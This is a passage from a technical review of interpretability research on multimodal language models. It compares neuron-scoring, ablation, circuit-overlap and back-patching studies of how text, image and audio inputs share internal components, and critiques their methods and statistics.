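The third kind of score is how much the model's output changes when a neuron is removed by setting z to zero. This score is the closest to what we want to know, but measuring it exactly takes a separate run for every neuron, and a 7-billion-parameter model can have over 500,000 neurons. So researchers estimate the change with gradients, remove neurons in groups, or measure the change only within the neuron's own layer.

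Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, compared several scores by removing the top 1% of neurons under each and measuring how much accuracy fell on questions about photographs:

| Score used to choose the neurons | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Activation frequency | 11.3% | 5.0% |
| Mean activation | 6.8% | 22.1% |
| Direct contribution to the answer | 7.4% | 9.8% |
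| Removal in groups | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| Gradient estimate | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| Contribution that depends on important heads | 27.3% | 36.5% |

The last row is the paper's own method. It finds the 25 or 30 attention heads that matter most for a task, disrupts each one, and scores a neuron by how much that neuron's contribution to the correct answer drops. Without the heads, the method did about as well as the simpler scores (10.2% and 11.0%). The paper also tests the activation scores on reading text in images, but those results are identical in the two models to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

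Selecting neurons by activation frequency finds some that matter but misses many of the most important ones. The method by Wang and colleagues is limited for comparing modalities because it records activations only at the last token of the prompt. It therefore finds neurons that help form the answer but can miss neurons that process the image tokens earlier.

### Early searches

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) connected an image encoder to a frozen text model through a single linear projection. They estimated each neuron's effect on the caption with a linear approximation, then used the model's output vocabulary to find the words that the neuron promotes. Some neurons responded to particular things in the image and promoted the matching words. Changing the activity of these neurons could remove a concept from the caption,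 so they have a causal effect on its content. Because the text model was frozen, the neurons must have acquired their links to words from text alone.

Schwettmann and colleagues also concluded that the image vectors have no interpretable meaning when they enter the model, and that the translation happens inside it. Krojer and colleagues later found that image tokens at the input already match text vectors from the middle layers, which makes this conclusion less certain.

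Neurons that link images to words are evidence of sharing. Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *MINER*, looked for neurons specific to one modality instead, in Qwen2-VL and Qwen2-Audio:

1. They sorted the tokens into text, image, video, audio and special tokens, such as the markers around an image.
2. For each neuron and each kind of token, they computed five scores: the share of tokens with positive activation, the mean, the maximum, and two averages weighted by attention.
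3. They combined the scores and added them up over all samples.
4. They selected the highest-scoring neurons, with or without a fixed quota for each layer or modality.
5. They set the selected neurons, about 2% of the total, to zero.

Huang and colleagues selected neurons using different combinations of datasets, then removed those neurons. With the most damaging combination for each model, the average score fell from 0.56 to 0.24 in Qwen2-VL and from 0.69 to 0.31 in Qwen2-Audio. Removing a random 2% of neurons had almost no effect. In Qwen2-VL, the average after removal ranged from 0.24 to 0.51 across 15 combinations, and it was 0.46 when they used all four datasets.

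The main experiment also removed the neurons for every modality at once, so it can't show that any of them are specific to one. The selection method doesn't require a neuron to be unimportant for other modalities, and the same neuron can be on several lists. In Qwen2-Audio, accuracy on the text-only test MMLU fell from 0.40 to 0.01 or less whichever set of neurons was removed. Guessing among MMLU's four options would score about 0.25, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers. This suggests that the removal damaged its general ability to write.

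Huang and colleagues found most of their neurons in the early layers, whereas Wang and colleagues found theirs mainly in the middle and late layers. The different ways they scored neurons could explain much of this difference. A score based on activation can be high in any layer, but a score based on direct contribution to the answer favours later layers, where less computation remains.

### How often groups of neurons activate

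Wu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Multimodal Processing*, counted activations for text, images and audio in the same model. They first used balanced k-means clustering to sort the neurons of each feed-forward network into equal-sized groups by the similarity of their incoming weights. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts all three modalities, has 296 groups of 64 neurons in each of its 28 layers. LLaVA-NeXT-8B, which accepts text and images, has 256 groups in each of its 32 layers. Wu and colleagues call the groups "experts", but every token passes through all of them, unlike in models trained with experts.

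For each token, the researchers summed the activations in each group and rescaled the sums so that every layer had the same mean and spread. They then ranked all the groups in the model by these sums and counted a fixed top percentage as active. A group's frequency is the share of a modality's tokens that activate it. The data were 10,000 samples each of exam questions, images and recordings of English read aloud, with no text instructions accompanying the images or recordings.

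A group counts as shared if its frequency is above 0.05 in every modality and no two modalities differ by more than 0.1. It counts as specific to a modality if its frequency there is at least 0.1 higher than in the others.

In LLaVA-NeXT, image tokens activated more groups than text tokens did in roughly the first ten layers, and the two patterns became more alike in the last seven. Qwen2.5-Omni had almost no shared groups in its earliest layers and many in the middle. The groups specific to images or audio were mainly in the early and middle layers, although many audio groups were also in later layers. The few shared groups with an average frequency above 0.3 were mostly in the deeper layers.

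Images had the most specific groups, followed by audio and then text. Wu and colleagues don't list the counts, but we can estimate them from a later experiment that kept only certain groups. The shared groups account for 82.0% of the feed-forward parameters, and adding the image, audio or text groups raises this by 6.3, 4.3 or 3.9 percentage points. Out of 8,288 groups, that is about 520 for images, 360 for audio and 320 for text.

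### What could produce the ranking

The average frequency over all groups is the same for text, images and audio, however many tokens each has, because the frequency is calculated per token and every token activates the same number of groups. This casts doubt on Wu and colleagues' suggestion that images have more specific groups because they have more tokens, which require more processing by the network.

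Sampling noise can't explain the ranking either. Even if all the tokens in a sample behaved identically, a frequency of 0.1 measured over 10,000 samples would have a standard error of only 0.003, far below the threshold of 0.1.

Repetition among tokens is a more likely explanation. Suppose a model has 100 groups and each token activates eight. If text tokens vary enough to use all the groups equally, every group has a text frequency of 0.08. If image tokens resemble one another and use only 20 groups equally, each of those has an image frequency of 0.4. The threshold then gives 20 image-specific groups and no text-specific ones, because the other 80 groups are only 0.08 more frequent for text. This happens even though text and image tokens each activate eight groups. Image patches often repeat, as with the blue sky around a heron, and speech read aloud covers a narrow range of audio.

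The choice of threshold matters too. A group with frequencies of 0.45 for images and 0.34 for text counts as image-specific, although text activates it often. Another with frequencies of 0.09 and 0.001 doesn't count, although images activate it 90 times as often as text does. The gap between audio and text is only about 30 groups, so a slightly different threshold could easily reverse it. The lead for images is larger, but it could still come from repetition.

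The definition of sharing is very lenient. If every token activated groups at random, all groups would have about the same frequency in every modality, and all would count as shared as long as that frequency was above 0.05. So the 82% of parameters in shared groups can't be compared with an 82% overlap between two masks.

The content of the data also affects the number of specific neurons. In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) compared how often neurons activated on five kinds of image paired with questions, using nearly the same number of tokens for each kind. In LLaVA-NeXT's language backbone, they found 2,120 neurons specific to aerial and satellite images but only 423 specific to documents. A different choice of images could change how many groups of neurons look specific to the whole modality.

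Wu and colleagues also tested what the groups do. They kept only the shared groups in Qwen2.5-Omni, then added back the groups specific to one modality. The table shows how many points each addition gained:

| Test | Type | Text groups | Image groups | Audio groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | Text | 6.2 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K | Text | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| MMStar | Images | 4.1 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| POPE | Images | 4.4 | 13.0 | 6.8 |
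| VocalSound | Audio | 2.2 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| MELD | Audio | 4.5 | 6.8 | 9.9 |

The matching groups helped most on all six tests, so the labels reflect some real specialisation. But the other groups also helped, and adding the image groups improved GSM8K, a set of written maths problems, almost as much as adding the text groups. Some of these gains may come from restoring more of the network. A control that kept the shared groups and added the same number of random ones would measure this effect, but the study's random control replaces all the groups, including the shared ones.

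### Comparing a text model with a vision-language model

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* reports one of the highest overlaps in this research, but it compares two models instead of two inputs to one model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved written maths problems from GSM8K, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved geometry problems with diagrams. Of the 6,312 neurons selected in either model, 4,703 (74.5%) were selected in both. Four other pairs of models had overlaps of 48.0% to 71.5%.

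A neuron qualified if removing it changed the output by more than a threshold on every problem. In practice, the study measured the change only within the neuron's own layer. For a feed-forward neuron, this amounts to:

score = ||z||² × ||w||²

||z|| is the norm of the neuron's activations over all tokens, and ||w|| is the norm of its outgoing weights. This is exactly the sum of the squared Wanda scores of those weights. The score therefore measures the size of a signal, like the pruning masks, and doesn't show whether the signal affects the answer. Requiring a large signal on every problem also favours neurons that are highly active whatever the input.

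The two models' backbones are closely related, so a high overlap is likely. Neuron 100 in one model would have no particular connection to neuron 100 in an unrelated model. The comparison makes sense only because these models inherited the same neurons, and they probably inherited similar weight sizes too. The study describes the pair with 48.0% overlap as having different backbones, but elsewhere lists both models under Llama 3.

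Each prompt to both models contained the written problem and the model's own worked solution, and the vision-language model also received the diagram. Much of the overlap could therefore come from reading and writing maths in words. To test this, researchers could give Qwen2.5-VL the diagrams alone and compare the neurons that respond with those that respond to text.

Chance would produce much less overlap than the observed IoU of 0.745. Most of the shared neurons are columns of the attention key matrices, and this design has only 512 such columns per layer, or 14,336 in total. If four fifths of each model's selected neurons were keys, two random selections of keys would have an IoU of about 0.18, which is far higher than the chance level across all the model's neurons.

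Removing the shared neurons reduced accuracy on MathVista, a test of maths with images, to zero in three vision-language models. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers and matrices reduced one of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MathVista scores from 48.8 to 36.4. The study concludes that the shared neurons are necessary for multi-step reasoning and specific to it.

The first conclusion is well supported, but the results count against the second. Scores also fell to zero on every other test, including POPE, where guessing yes or no would get about half the questions right. Even the MathVista score for answer format fell to zero. The models had probably stopped producing usable text, so the result doesn't show that the neurons have a special role in reasoning.

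The study also amplified individual neurons and looked at the words the models then produced. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a classifier linked 80.4% of the neurons to maths. But the prompts were maths problems, so the outputs would have contained many mathematical words anyway.

#### Transferring reasoning through the shared neurons

The researchers then used the shared neurons to improve the vision-language models. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the vision-language model's weights from the text model's and kept a low-rank approximation of the difference, which captures its main patterns with far fewer numbers. They added part of this to the vision-language model, changing only the shared neurons:

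W_new = W_VL + β × M(Δ_r)

Δ_r is the low-rank difference, M sets it to zero outside the shared neurons, and β, between 0 and 1, controls the size of the change.

Updating Qwen2.5-VL-7B's shared neurons with weights from a text model raised its MathVista score with written-out reasoning from 48.8 to 53.3 and barely changed its POPE score (86.2 to 86.5). Across five models, the average gain on the same MathVista measure was 1.7 points. Weights from a text model can therefore improve reasoning about images without harming basic perception, at least on these tests. A simple linear merge on the same neurons raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MathVista score to 52.4, so the low-rank step adds little. It is less clear whether the gain depends on using shared neurons, which could be tested by applying the update to an equal number of neurons outside the shared set.

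### Steering and reliance

In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether neurons shared by audio and text can change a model's answer and whether the model needs them. They studied three models, using recordings with 24 labels: nine animals, five emotions, two speaker genders and eight languages. They also wrote five short descriptions for each label, such as "The speaker feels angry."

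One study averaged each neuron's activation over the recordings for a label and subtracted its average for the other labels in the same task. This removes neurons that are highly active for every label. The study did the same with the descriptions, took the top 100 or 200 neurons from each, and called those in both lists cross-modal concept neurons.

The average IoU between the audio and text lists was 0.09 to 0.26, depending on the model and task, compared with about 0.0001 to 0.0002 by chance. Lists for different labels also overlapped far more than chance. In Qwen2.5-Omni, audio and text lists for the same emotion shared about 30 of their 100 neurons, while lists for different emotions, such as angry speech and a description of happiness, shared about 20. Much of the overlap is therefore not specific to the label. The extra overlap for matching labels was still statistically significant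 in all nine combinations of model and task that Lin and colleagues could test.

Comparing whole activation vectors would have mostly missed this match. Whether the labels matched explained less than 10% of the variation in cosine similarity in every case, but 9% to 92% of the variation in neuron overlap. The low similarity that Shukor and Cord measured between average image and text vectors could hide a similar match in a small number of neurons.

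To steer a model, Lin and colleagues calculated how the text activations for a target label differed from those for the recording's true label, and added this difference to the shared neurons. They then counted how often the model chose the target. To measure reliance, they set the shared neurons for a whole task to zero, removing more and more until accuracy fell by over 10% and stayed down. The table compares this point with the point at which the other three tasks declined:

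| Model | Task | Labels steered better than with random neurons | Neurons removed before the task declines | Neurons removed before the other tasks decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Animals | 4 of 9 | 1,745 | 36,014 |
| | Emotion | 5 of 5 | 1,618 | 71,812 |
| | Gender | 2 of 2 | 1,255 | 264,115 |
| | Language | 7 of 8 | 3,817 | 107,461 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Animals | 6 of 9 | 984 | 123,275 |
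| | Emotion | 4 of 5 | 5,862 | 180,203 |
| | Gender | 1 of 2 | 74,073 | 251,664 |
| | Language | 6 of 8 | 19,538 | 102,782 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | Animals | 2 of 9 | 5,973 | 5,973 |
| | Emotion | 4 of 5 | 10,336 | 26,763 |
| | Gender | 0 of 2 | 317 | 93,948 |
| | Language | 1 of 8 | 5,430 | 5,430 |

Steering worked for 42 of the 72 combinations of model and label. In ten of the 12 combinations of model and task, removing the neurons for a task harmed that task before the others. The two tests can give different results. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, steering failed for both genders, but removing only 317 neurons impaired gender recognition. For animals, steering worked for two labels, but removing the neurons harmed all the tasks at the same point.

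DeSTA2.5-Audio has a frozen backbone and receives a transcript when it detects speech. The transcript can reveal the language without the audio tokens, which may explain the weak results for language identification. The transcript can't explain the results for animals, since almost none of those recordings have one.

The evidence that Audio Flamingo 3 relies on shared gender neurons is weak. Its performance on the gender task declined only after Lin and colleagues removed 74,073 neurons, 14% of all the feed-forward neurons in its backbone. When they resampled the test recordings, performance declined on the gender task before the other tasks in only 39% of the samples.

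In further controls on the emotion task in Qwen2.5-Omni, Lin and colleagues replaced "angry" with "furious" and the other labels with synonyms. This selected many of the same neurons (IoU of about 0.52), and removing the new set did nearly as much damage as removing the original. The neurons therefore respond to more than a particular word. Steering the selected neurons also still worked better than steering random ones when the random sets had the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set.

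In their most important control, Lin and colleagues removed neurons only at the audio tokens. The questions are multiple-choice and name the emotions in the text, so removing neurons at every token could make the options harder for the model to read. With removal limited to the audio tokens, emotion recognition declined after 12,804 neurons instead of 1,618, and the other tasks declined only after 189,409. The model does rely on these neurons when it processes audio, but much of the decline in the main experiment came from removing them at the text tokens.

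### Separating the task from the modality

Wang and colleagues separated the effect of the task from that of the modality by changing only the instruction given with each image. They asked LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL to answer a question about the image, read the text in it, write a caption, or decide whether a given caption matched it.

They used their own score to select the top 1% of neurons for each task, then sorted these into 15 groups by which tasks shared them. Most of the selected neurons belonged to only one task, even though every task used the same images. A low overlap between text and image neurons could therefore come from a difference in tasks, as with the text-only circuits.

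The table shows how much performance Qwen2.5-VL lost when Wang and colleagues removed different groups of neurons. The random sets were the same size as the most damaging shared group.

| Task tested | Neurons for this task only | Most damaging shared group | Random neurons | Neurons shared by all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 14.8% | 26.0% (questions and matching) | 1.3% | 4.1% |
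| Reading text | 9.2% | 12.5% (questions and reading) | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| Captions | 7.4% | 16.1% (questions, reading and captions) | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| Matching | 1.8% | 3.4% (questions and matching) | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The random sets show that the number of neurons removed doesn't fully explain the damage. The comparison favours the shared groups, because each is the worst of seven while the random result is an average of ten trials, but this probably isn't enough to explain gaps this large. A stricter control would also match the neurons' layers, as Lin and colleagues did, and their activity, since many random neurons may do little on any given input.

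The neurons a model needs for captioning can also change with the content of the image. Many of the photographs contained writing, so Wang and colleagues covered it up and tested captioning again. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing the neurons shared by question answering, reading and captioning then reduced captioning performance by 7.7%, compared with 16.1% when the writing was visible. Removing the neurons shared only by question answering and captioning reduced it by 13.3%, up from 6.1%.

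## Comparing the circuits that solve the same task in two modalities

Wang and colleagues kept the images the same and changed the task, and the important neurons changed too. To isolate the effect of modality, researchers can give a model the same task in text and then as an image or recording, and compare the circuits that solve it. Nikankin and colleagues did this for images. Each component of their circuits is an attention head or neuron at one position in the prompt, so a neuron that matters at two positions counts as two components.

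### How to find a circuit

In the counting task, the text prompt lists seven objects, such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree", and asks how many times "tree" appears. The image prompt shows a picture of the objects and asks how many trees are in it. For each version, the search works like this:

1. Pair every prompt with a counterfactual, which is another prompt of the same kind with a different answer. If the first list contains two trees, the answer to the counterfactual might be 3.
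2. Run the model on both prompts and record the activation of every component.
3. Measure the logit difference (LD), which is the model's raw score for "2" minus its raw score for "3".
4. Estimate how much the logit difference would change if one component had its counterfactual activation and everything else stayed the same.
5. Average these estimates over many prompts and rank the components.
6. Keep the highest-ranked components, adding more until the circuit's faithfulness exceeds 80%.

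Activation patching would be too slow for so many components, so Nikankin and colleagues use attribution patching with integrated gradients, which scores them all together:

score = |(a′ − a) × g|

Here a is the component's activation on the prompt, a′ is its activation on the counterfactual, and g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the prompt and 0.5 on the counterfactual, and g is 0.4, the score is 0.6. g is an average over five inputs spaced between the counterfactual and the prompt, which makes the estimate more reliable for large changes. The score leaves out the sign of the effect, so a component that pushes the model towards the wrong answer can also rank highly.

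To test a circuit, the researchers run the model on new prompts and give every component outside the circuit its counterfactual activation. They then calculate:

faithfulness = (LD with the circuit − LD with everything replaced) / (LD of the full model − LD with everything replaced)

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 6. With everything replaced, the model in effect answers the counterfactual prompt, so the difference might be −6. If the circuit alone gives 4, it recovers 10 of the 12 points between those values, so its faithfulness is 83%. A circuit with a logit difference of 0, which favours neither answer, would still score 50%, so faithfulness is not a measure of accuracy.

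### Five tasks in text and images

Nikankin and colleagues studied five tasks in Qwen2-VL-7B, Mistral's Pixtral-12B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. The table shows each circuit's size as a share of all components, with text first and images second.

| Task | Text version | Image version | Qwen2-VL | Pixtral | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | List of objects | Picture of the objects | 5%, 8% | 7%, 20% | 5%, 20% |
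| Arithmetic | Written calculation | Picture of the calculation | 1%, 3% | 6%, 7% | 2%, 5% |
| Ordering | Description of four coloured objects in a row | Picture of the scene | 2%, 8% | 5%, 20% | 2%, 7% |
| Factual recall | Name of a person or landmark | Photograph | 2%, 8% | 5%, 20% | 5%, 20% |
| Sentiment | Description of a scene | Picture of the scene | 2%, 10% | 20%, 20% | 10%, 20% |

These sizes average 5% for text and 13% for images, slightly below the 7% and 15% that Nikankin and colleagues report. They attribute the larger image circuits to the greater number of image tokens. But more tokens also increase the total number of components, so this explains why image circuits contain more components better than it explains why they contain a larger percentage of the total.

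Some of the circuits may also be bigger than necessary. None of the 30 is between 10% and 20% in size, and several of those at 20% have around 90% faithfulness or more. The search probably took large steps in that range and overshot the 80% target.

### Where the circuits overlap

The researchers divided each circuit into three parts by position. The data part covers the list or picture, the query part the question, and the answer part the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They matched the query and answer positions between the two versions. An image patch has no matching word, so for the data part they compared only which heads and neurons appeared at any position.

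The normalised IoU was close to zero for the data parts, and averaged 12% for the query parts and 38% for the answer parts. The query figure is surprisingly low, because the question is almost identical in both versions. The model evidently uses largely different components to process the same words, depending on whether they follow a list or a picture. Gemma-3 showed the same separation, although its developers included images in the backbone's pretraining.

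The unequal circuit sizes account for some of the gap. If the query parts for factual recall in Qwen2-VL had the same proportions as the whole circuits, their normalised IoU could be at most 24%. The query parts' average of 12% is therefore less extreme than it looks, and 38% for the answer parts is fairly high. The answer figure could be slightly inflated if components at the last token are concentrated in certain layers, because the random baseline doesn't match the circuits' distribution across layers.

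Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, also found little overlap for counting, in a small model trained from scratch. They removed attention heads one at a time to find the smallest set that preserved the right answer. In 73.58% of cases, the sets for text and images had no head in common. This result is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the sets, because small sets often have no overlap by chance. For example, two pairs of heads chosen at random from 24 would have no head in common 84% of the time.

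The model's mistakes are better evidence of separation. Pang and colleagues trained it to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 stones in pictures of a Go board. It counted 50 to 99 characters perfectly but got every picture with 50 to 99 stones wrong. Yet in this range it judged with over 70% accuracy whether a picture and a list contained the same number of items. So the model had some common measure of quantity but couldn't use it to give the number of stones in these pictures.

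### Swapping parts of the circuits

Two sets of components can do the same job even if they share few members. Nikankin and colleagues tested for this by swapping the query parts of the text and image circuits. For text prompts, they kept the text circuit's data and answer parts active but used the image circuit's query part. They did the reverse for image prompts and averaged the two faithfulness scores, then rescaled the average so that a random query part of the same size scores 0 and the original circuit scores 1.

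The swap changes only which components stay active. It doesn't copy any activity from the image run, so the image circuit's components have to process the text prompt themselves.

Swapping the query or answer parts between the two circuits hardly reduced faithfulness, but swapping the data parts reduced it to the random baseline. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the circuits use different components to do equivalent work on the question and the answer, but that their data parts do completely different work.

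The first conclusion is plausible, because a random set of components performed much worse. But the IoU gives every component equal weight, and the shared ones could account for most of the performance. If two query parts have 1,000 components each and share 214, their IoU is only 0.12, but the swap would still succeed if those 214 produced most of the effect. Swapping only the components that the two circuits don't share would distinguish between these explanations.

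The failed swap of the data parts shows that the components for pictures can't replace those for words, even when the researchers keep the picture components active at every data position. It is weaker evidence that the two parts do completely different work, because losing a few essential components could make the whole circuit fail even if the rest did similar things.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what the image components might be doing. For Gemma-3-4B, Yang and colleagues trained transcoders, networks that imitate each feed-forward block using units that are easier to interpret. When the image showed "1+2", some units in the middle layers responded to the visual form of the numeral 3. Units that combined visual and verbal meaning appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. Some of the arithmetic may therefore happen in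 a visual form before the model turns the result into words. But Yang and colleagues grouped the units by hand, and note that it is hard to tell units that carry out a calculation from units that represent its result.

### Back-patching

All three models were usually more accurate with text than with images. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that this was because image tokens become similar to text tokens too late. At each layer, they matched every image token to the most similar token in the text version of the prompt. The average similarity rose with depth, but it was highest after the question and answer tokens had taken in most of the information.

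To test this explanation, they ran the model on an image prompt and saved the image tokens' vectors from a later layer. They then reran the model, replacing the image tokens' vectors at an earlier layer with the saved ones, a method called back-patching. For counting in Qwen2-VL, the best results came from moving vectors from three layers around layer 20 to three layers around layer 15.

Image accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap to text. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on sentiment, about a quarter of the total gain over all 15 combinations of model and task, but on factual recall the three models gained only 0.3 to 2.4 points. Pixtral was already more accurate with images than with text on counting and ordering, so it had no gap to close on those tasks.

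The researchers tried several hundred combinations of layers for each task and reported the best one, so a reported gain could be due to chance. Suppose back-patching changed 5% of the answers on the 383 counting images at random, with equal chances of gaining or losing a correct answer. Accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so the best of many combinations could easily look a few points better. Chance is unlikely to explain the results on VQAv2, where the models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points, because the standard deviation with the 3,000 prompts used there would be only 0.4 points.

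Back-patching also gives the image tokens extra processing, which might help whether or not they become more like text. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the list or description in the text prompts. The gain was smaller than for images in about 79% of cases, but the text versions often had little room to improve. Qwen2-VL, for example, already answered 99.2% of the written arithmetic questions correctly, so it could gain at most 0.8 percentage points. The control makes extra processing a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. With repeated back-patching, accuracy fell after the first round in all but one combination of model and task.

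Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence about the timing in *Counting Circuits*. They made pairs of pictures with different numbers of dots and copied the vectors of the image tokens from one run to the other. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this often changed the model's answer before about layer 15, but much less often after that, as the last token of the prompt became increasingly important. Changes to the image tokens in later layers therefore come too late to affect the count, as Nikankin and colleagues suggested.

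In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) replaced the vectors of PaliGemma-3B's image tokens in the last layers with those from layers 2 to 4, and the output barely changed. They infer that the model transforms image tokens little or not at all. If so, moving later vectors to earlier layers should make little difference, contrary to the explanation above. But the output would also stay the same if the model had already used the image information in earlier layers. The output changed more when they put the early vectors into the middle layers instead.

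### Speech and written text

In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to two models that accept speech, Qwen2-Audio-7B and Ultravox (with Llama 3.1 8B as its backbone). Each model received a sentence as text or synthetic speech, then answered a question about it by choosing A or B. The counterfactual changed one detail, such as "two years" to "three years". Circuits with 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox exceeded the 80% threshold.

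| Part of the circuit | Images and text | Speech and text |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Near 0 | About 0.01 in Qwen2-Audio, above 0.40 in Ultravox |
| Query | 0.12 | 0.54 to 0.68 |
| Answer | 0.38 | 0.66 to 0.89 |

The interchange test gave the same pattern as with images. Cho and colleagues could swap the query and answer parts with little loss, but swapping the data parts brought performance close to the random baseline. They mention no exception for Ultravox, even though its data parts overlap by more than 0.40. Substantial overlap didn't make the parts interchangeable, which was also true of some text circuits that Rai and colleagues compared.

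#### What could explain the differences

Cho and colleagues don't explain why Ultravox has so much more overlap in its data parts than Qwen2-Audio. Circuit size can't be the reason, since the normalisation corrects for it. The reason may be a difference between the connectors. If Ultravox's connector produces vectors close to those of the written words, the backbone could process both with many of the same components. Cho and colleagues found that audio and text tokens became more similar with depth in both models, so their results don't show whether the connectors explain the difference in overlap.

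The number of audio tokens could also affect the measured overlap. Cho and colleagues calculate overlap over a shared set of positions. If they do this for the data parts too, a component counts as shared only when it matters at the same position in both versions. A connector that produces about one audio token per written token would then give a higher overlap than one that produces ten. Comparing the heads and neurons without their positions, as Nikankin and colleagues did, would test this.

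Two differences between the studies are more likely explanations for the gap between the speech and image results. A spoken sentence contains the same words as the written one, whereas a picture of seven objects has no words or fixed order. The answers were also simpler in the speech study, where the model always chose between the letters A and B, than in the image study, where it had to produce a number, a colour or a country. The model may need the same components to turn a choice into a letter in any multiple-choice question, whatever the modality.

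Some of the overlap between speech and text circuits may come from components that almost every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components in the circuits for all six of their text tasks. Fourteen were whole feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the first token. Researchers could estimate how much of the overlap between speech and text is general in this way by comparing it with the overlap between two unrelated text tasks.

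#### When speech and text disagree

Cho and colleagues also gave the models a recording and a transcript that contradicted each other. Both models tended to answer from the transcript. When the researchers removed the text circuit at the text tokens, Qwen2-Audio chose the answer from the recording in 82% of the adjective questions, up from 33%. They conclude that the text circuit suppresses the audio. But the model had only two options, so weakening the evidence for one would favour the other even without suppression. The experiment also can't show that the components are specific to text, because the same heads and neurons remained active at the audio tokens.

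Back-patching the audio tokens raised the share of answers that followed the recording from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox. When the recording and transcript agreed, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy hardly changed. Cho and colleagues chose the layers on one set of prompts and measured the effect on another, which avoids reporting a combination that did best only by chance. With human voices, the gain was 13 points in Qwen2-Audio but only two in Ultravox.

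These experiments suggest another explanation for why back-patching works. The norm of Qwen2-Audio's audio tokens rose by about 46% after back-patching, and the model's attention to them increased. The gain could therefore come from the larger norm, even if the vectors became no more like text. The same could be true of images. Researchers could check by scaling the later layer's vectors down to the earlier layer's usual norm before inserting them.

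### How much depends on the method

Circuit discovery needs short prompts with a fixed template. Nikankin and colleagues discarded prompts that didn't fit and used only questions with one-word answers. When an answer had several tokens, they scored only the first, so the arithmetic circuits are the ones that predict the first digit. Pixtral got only about a quarter of the arithmetic questions right in either modality, which makes it unclear what its arithmetic circuits compute. Captions and long answers could depend on components that these tests don't reveal.

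The choice of counterfactual affects which components look important. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of circuits in text models, lists it among the main influences on the result, along with the dataset and performance measure. Che and colleagues changed only the number of dots between two pictures and found that the question tokens had almost no effect. Nikankin and colleagues chose their counterfactuals at random, so the object to be counted could also change, which would make components that process the question matter more.

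The scores are approximate. Li and Subramani compared two scoring methods, which disagreed about neurons as well as larger components. For the same task, the two methods' neuron circuits had an IoU of only 0.16. These circuits differ in definition and size from those in the image study, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an overlap of 12% between text and images looks less remarkable when two methods can disagree this much within one modality.

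Studies of newer models show that the measured overlap depends heavily on the cutoff. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranks the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-VL-8B twice, by how strongly they attend to the relevant image in a long prompt and, for text, to the relevant number. No head is in the top ten of both rankings, but two random sets of ten would also have no head in common about 92% of the time. The top image head ranks 118th for text and the top text head ranks 137th for images, so both would count as shared if the cutoff were the top 12%. The two tests also differ in format, which could change the rankings regardless of modality.

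*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) compares the attention heads that find evidence in text with those that find it in images within long documents. As more heads were selected, the overlap between the two sets, measured by intersection over union (IoU), rose from 0.143 to 0.379 under one score and fell from 0.333 to 0.212 under another. The most important heads therefore appear less shared than the rest under the first score and more shared under the second.

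As with pruning masks, several different circuits may be adequate for one task. Che and colleagues consider it intractable to isolate complete circuits in large vision-language models, partly because backup heads can take over when others fail. The successful swaps suggest that the query and answer parts also have more than one adequate circuit, since at least two different sets of components worked. The search returns the highest-scoring set, but a set that overlaps more with the other modality's circuit might work almost as well. Researchers could look for one by adding components in order of their combined score for text and images, and seeing how large a single circuit must be to reach 80% faithfulness on both.

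## Experts, separate weights and weight changes produced by training

In a dense model, researchers must infer from scores or ablations which weights matter for images. Specialisation is easier to see in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few blocks of feed-forward weights, because anyone running the model can record which blocks are used. Other models have separate weights for each modality by design. If the weights from before and after training on a modality are both available, subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones shows what the training changed.

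### Which tokens reach which experts

A mixture-of-experts layer has a pool of experts in place of the usual feed-forward network, plus a small router. The router gives every expert a score p for each token and selects the k experts with the highest scores. The layer then computes:

output = Σ wᵢ Eᵢ(h), with wᵢ = pᵢ / Σ pⱼ

Here h is the token's vector, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and both sums cover only the selected experts. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and the router sends each token to eight experts per layer. The router receives only the token's vector, with no label for whether the token came from text or an image. All tokens still share the attention weights.

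To measure how each modality uses an expert, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lit Up but Not Needed*, count how often the router selects it. P(e | image) is the fraction of all the selections by image tokens in a layer that go to expert e, and P(e | text) is the same for text tokens. They then calculate:

balanced text share = P(e | text) / (P(e | text) + P(e | image))

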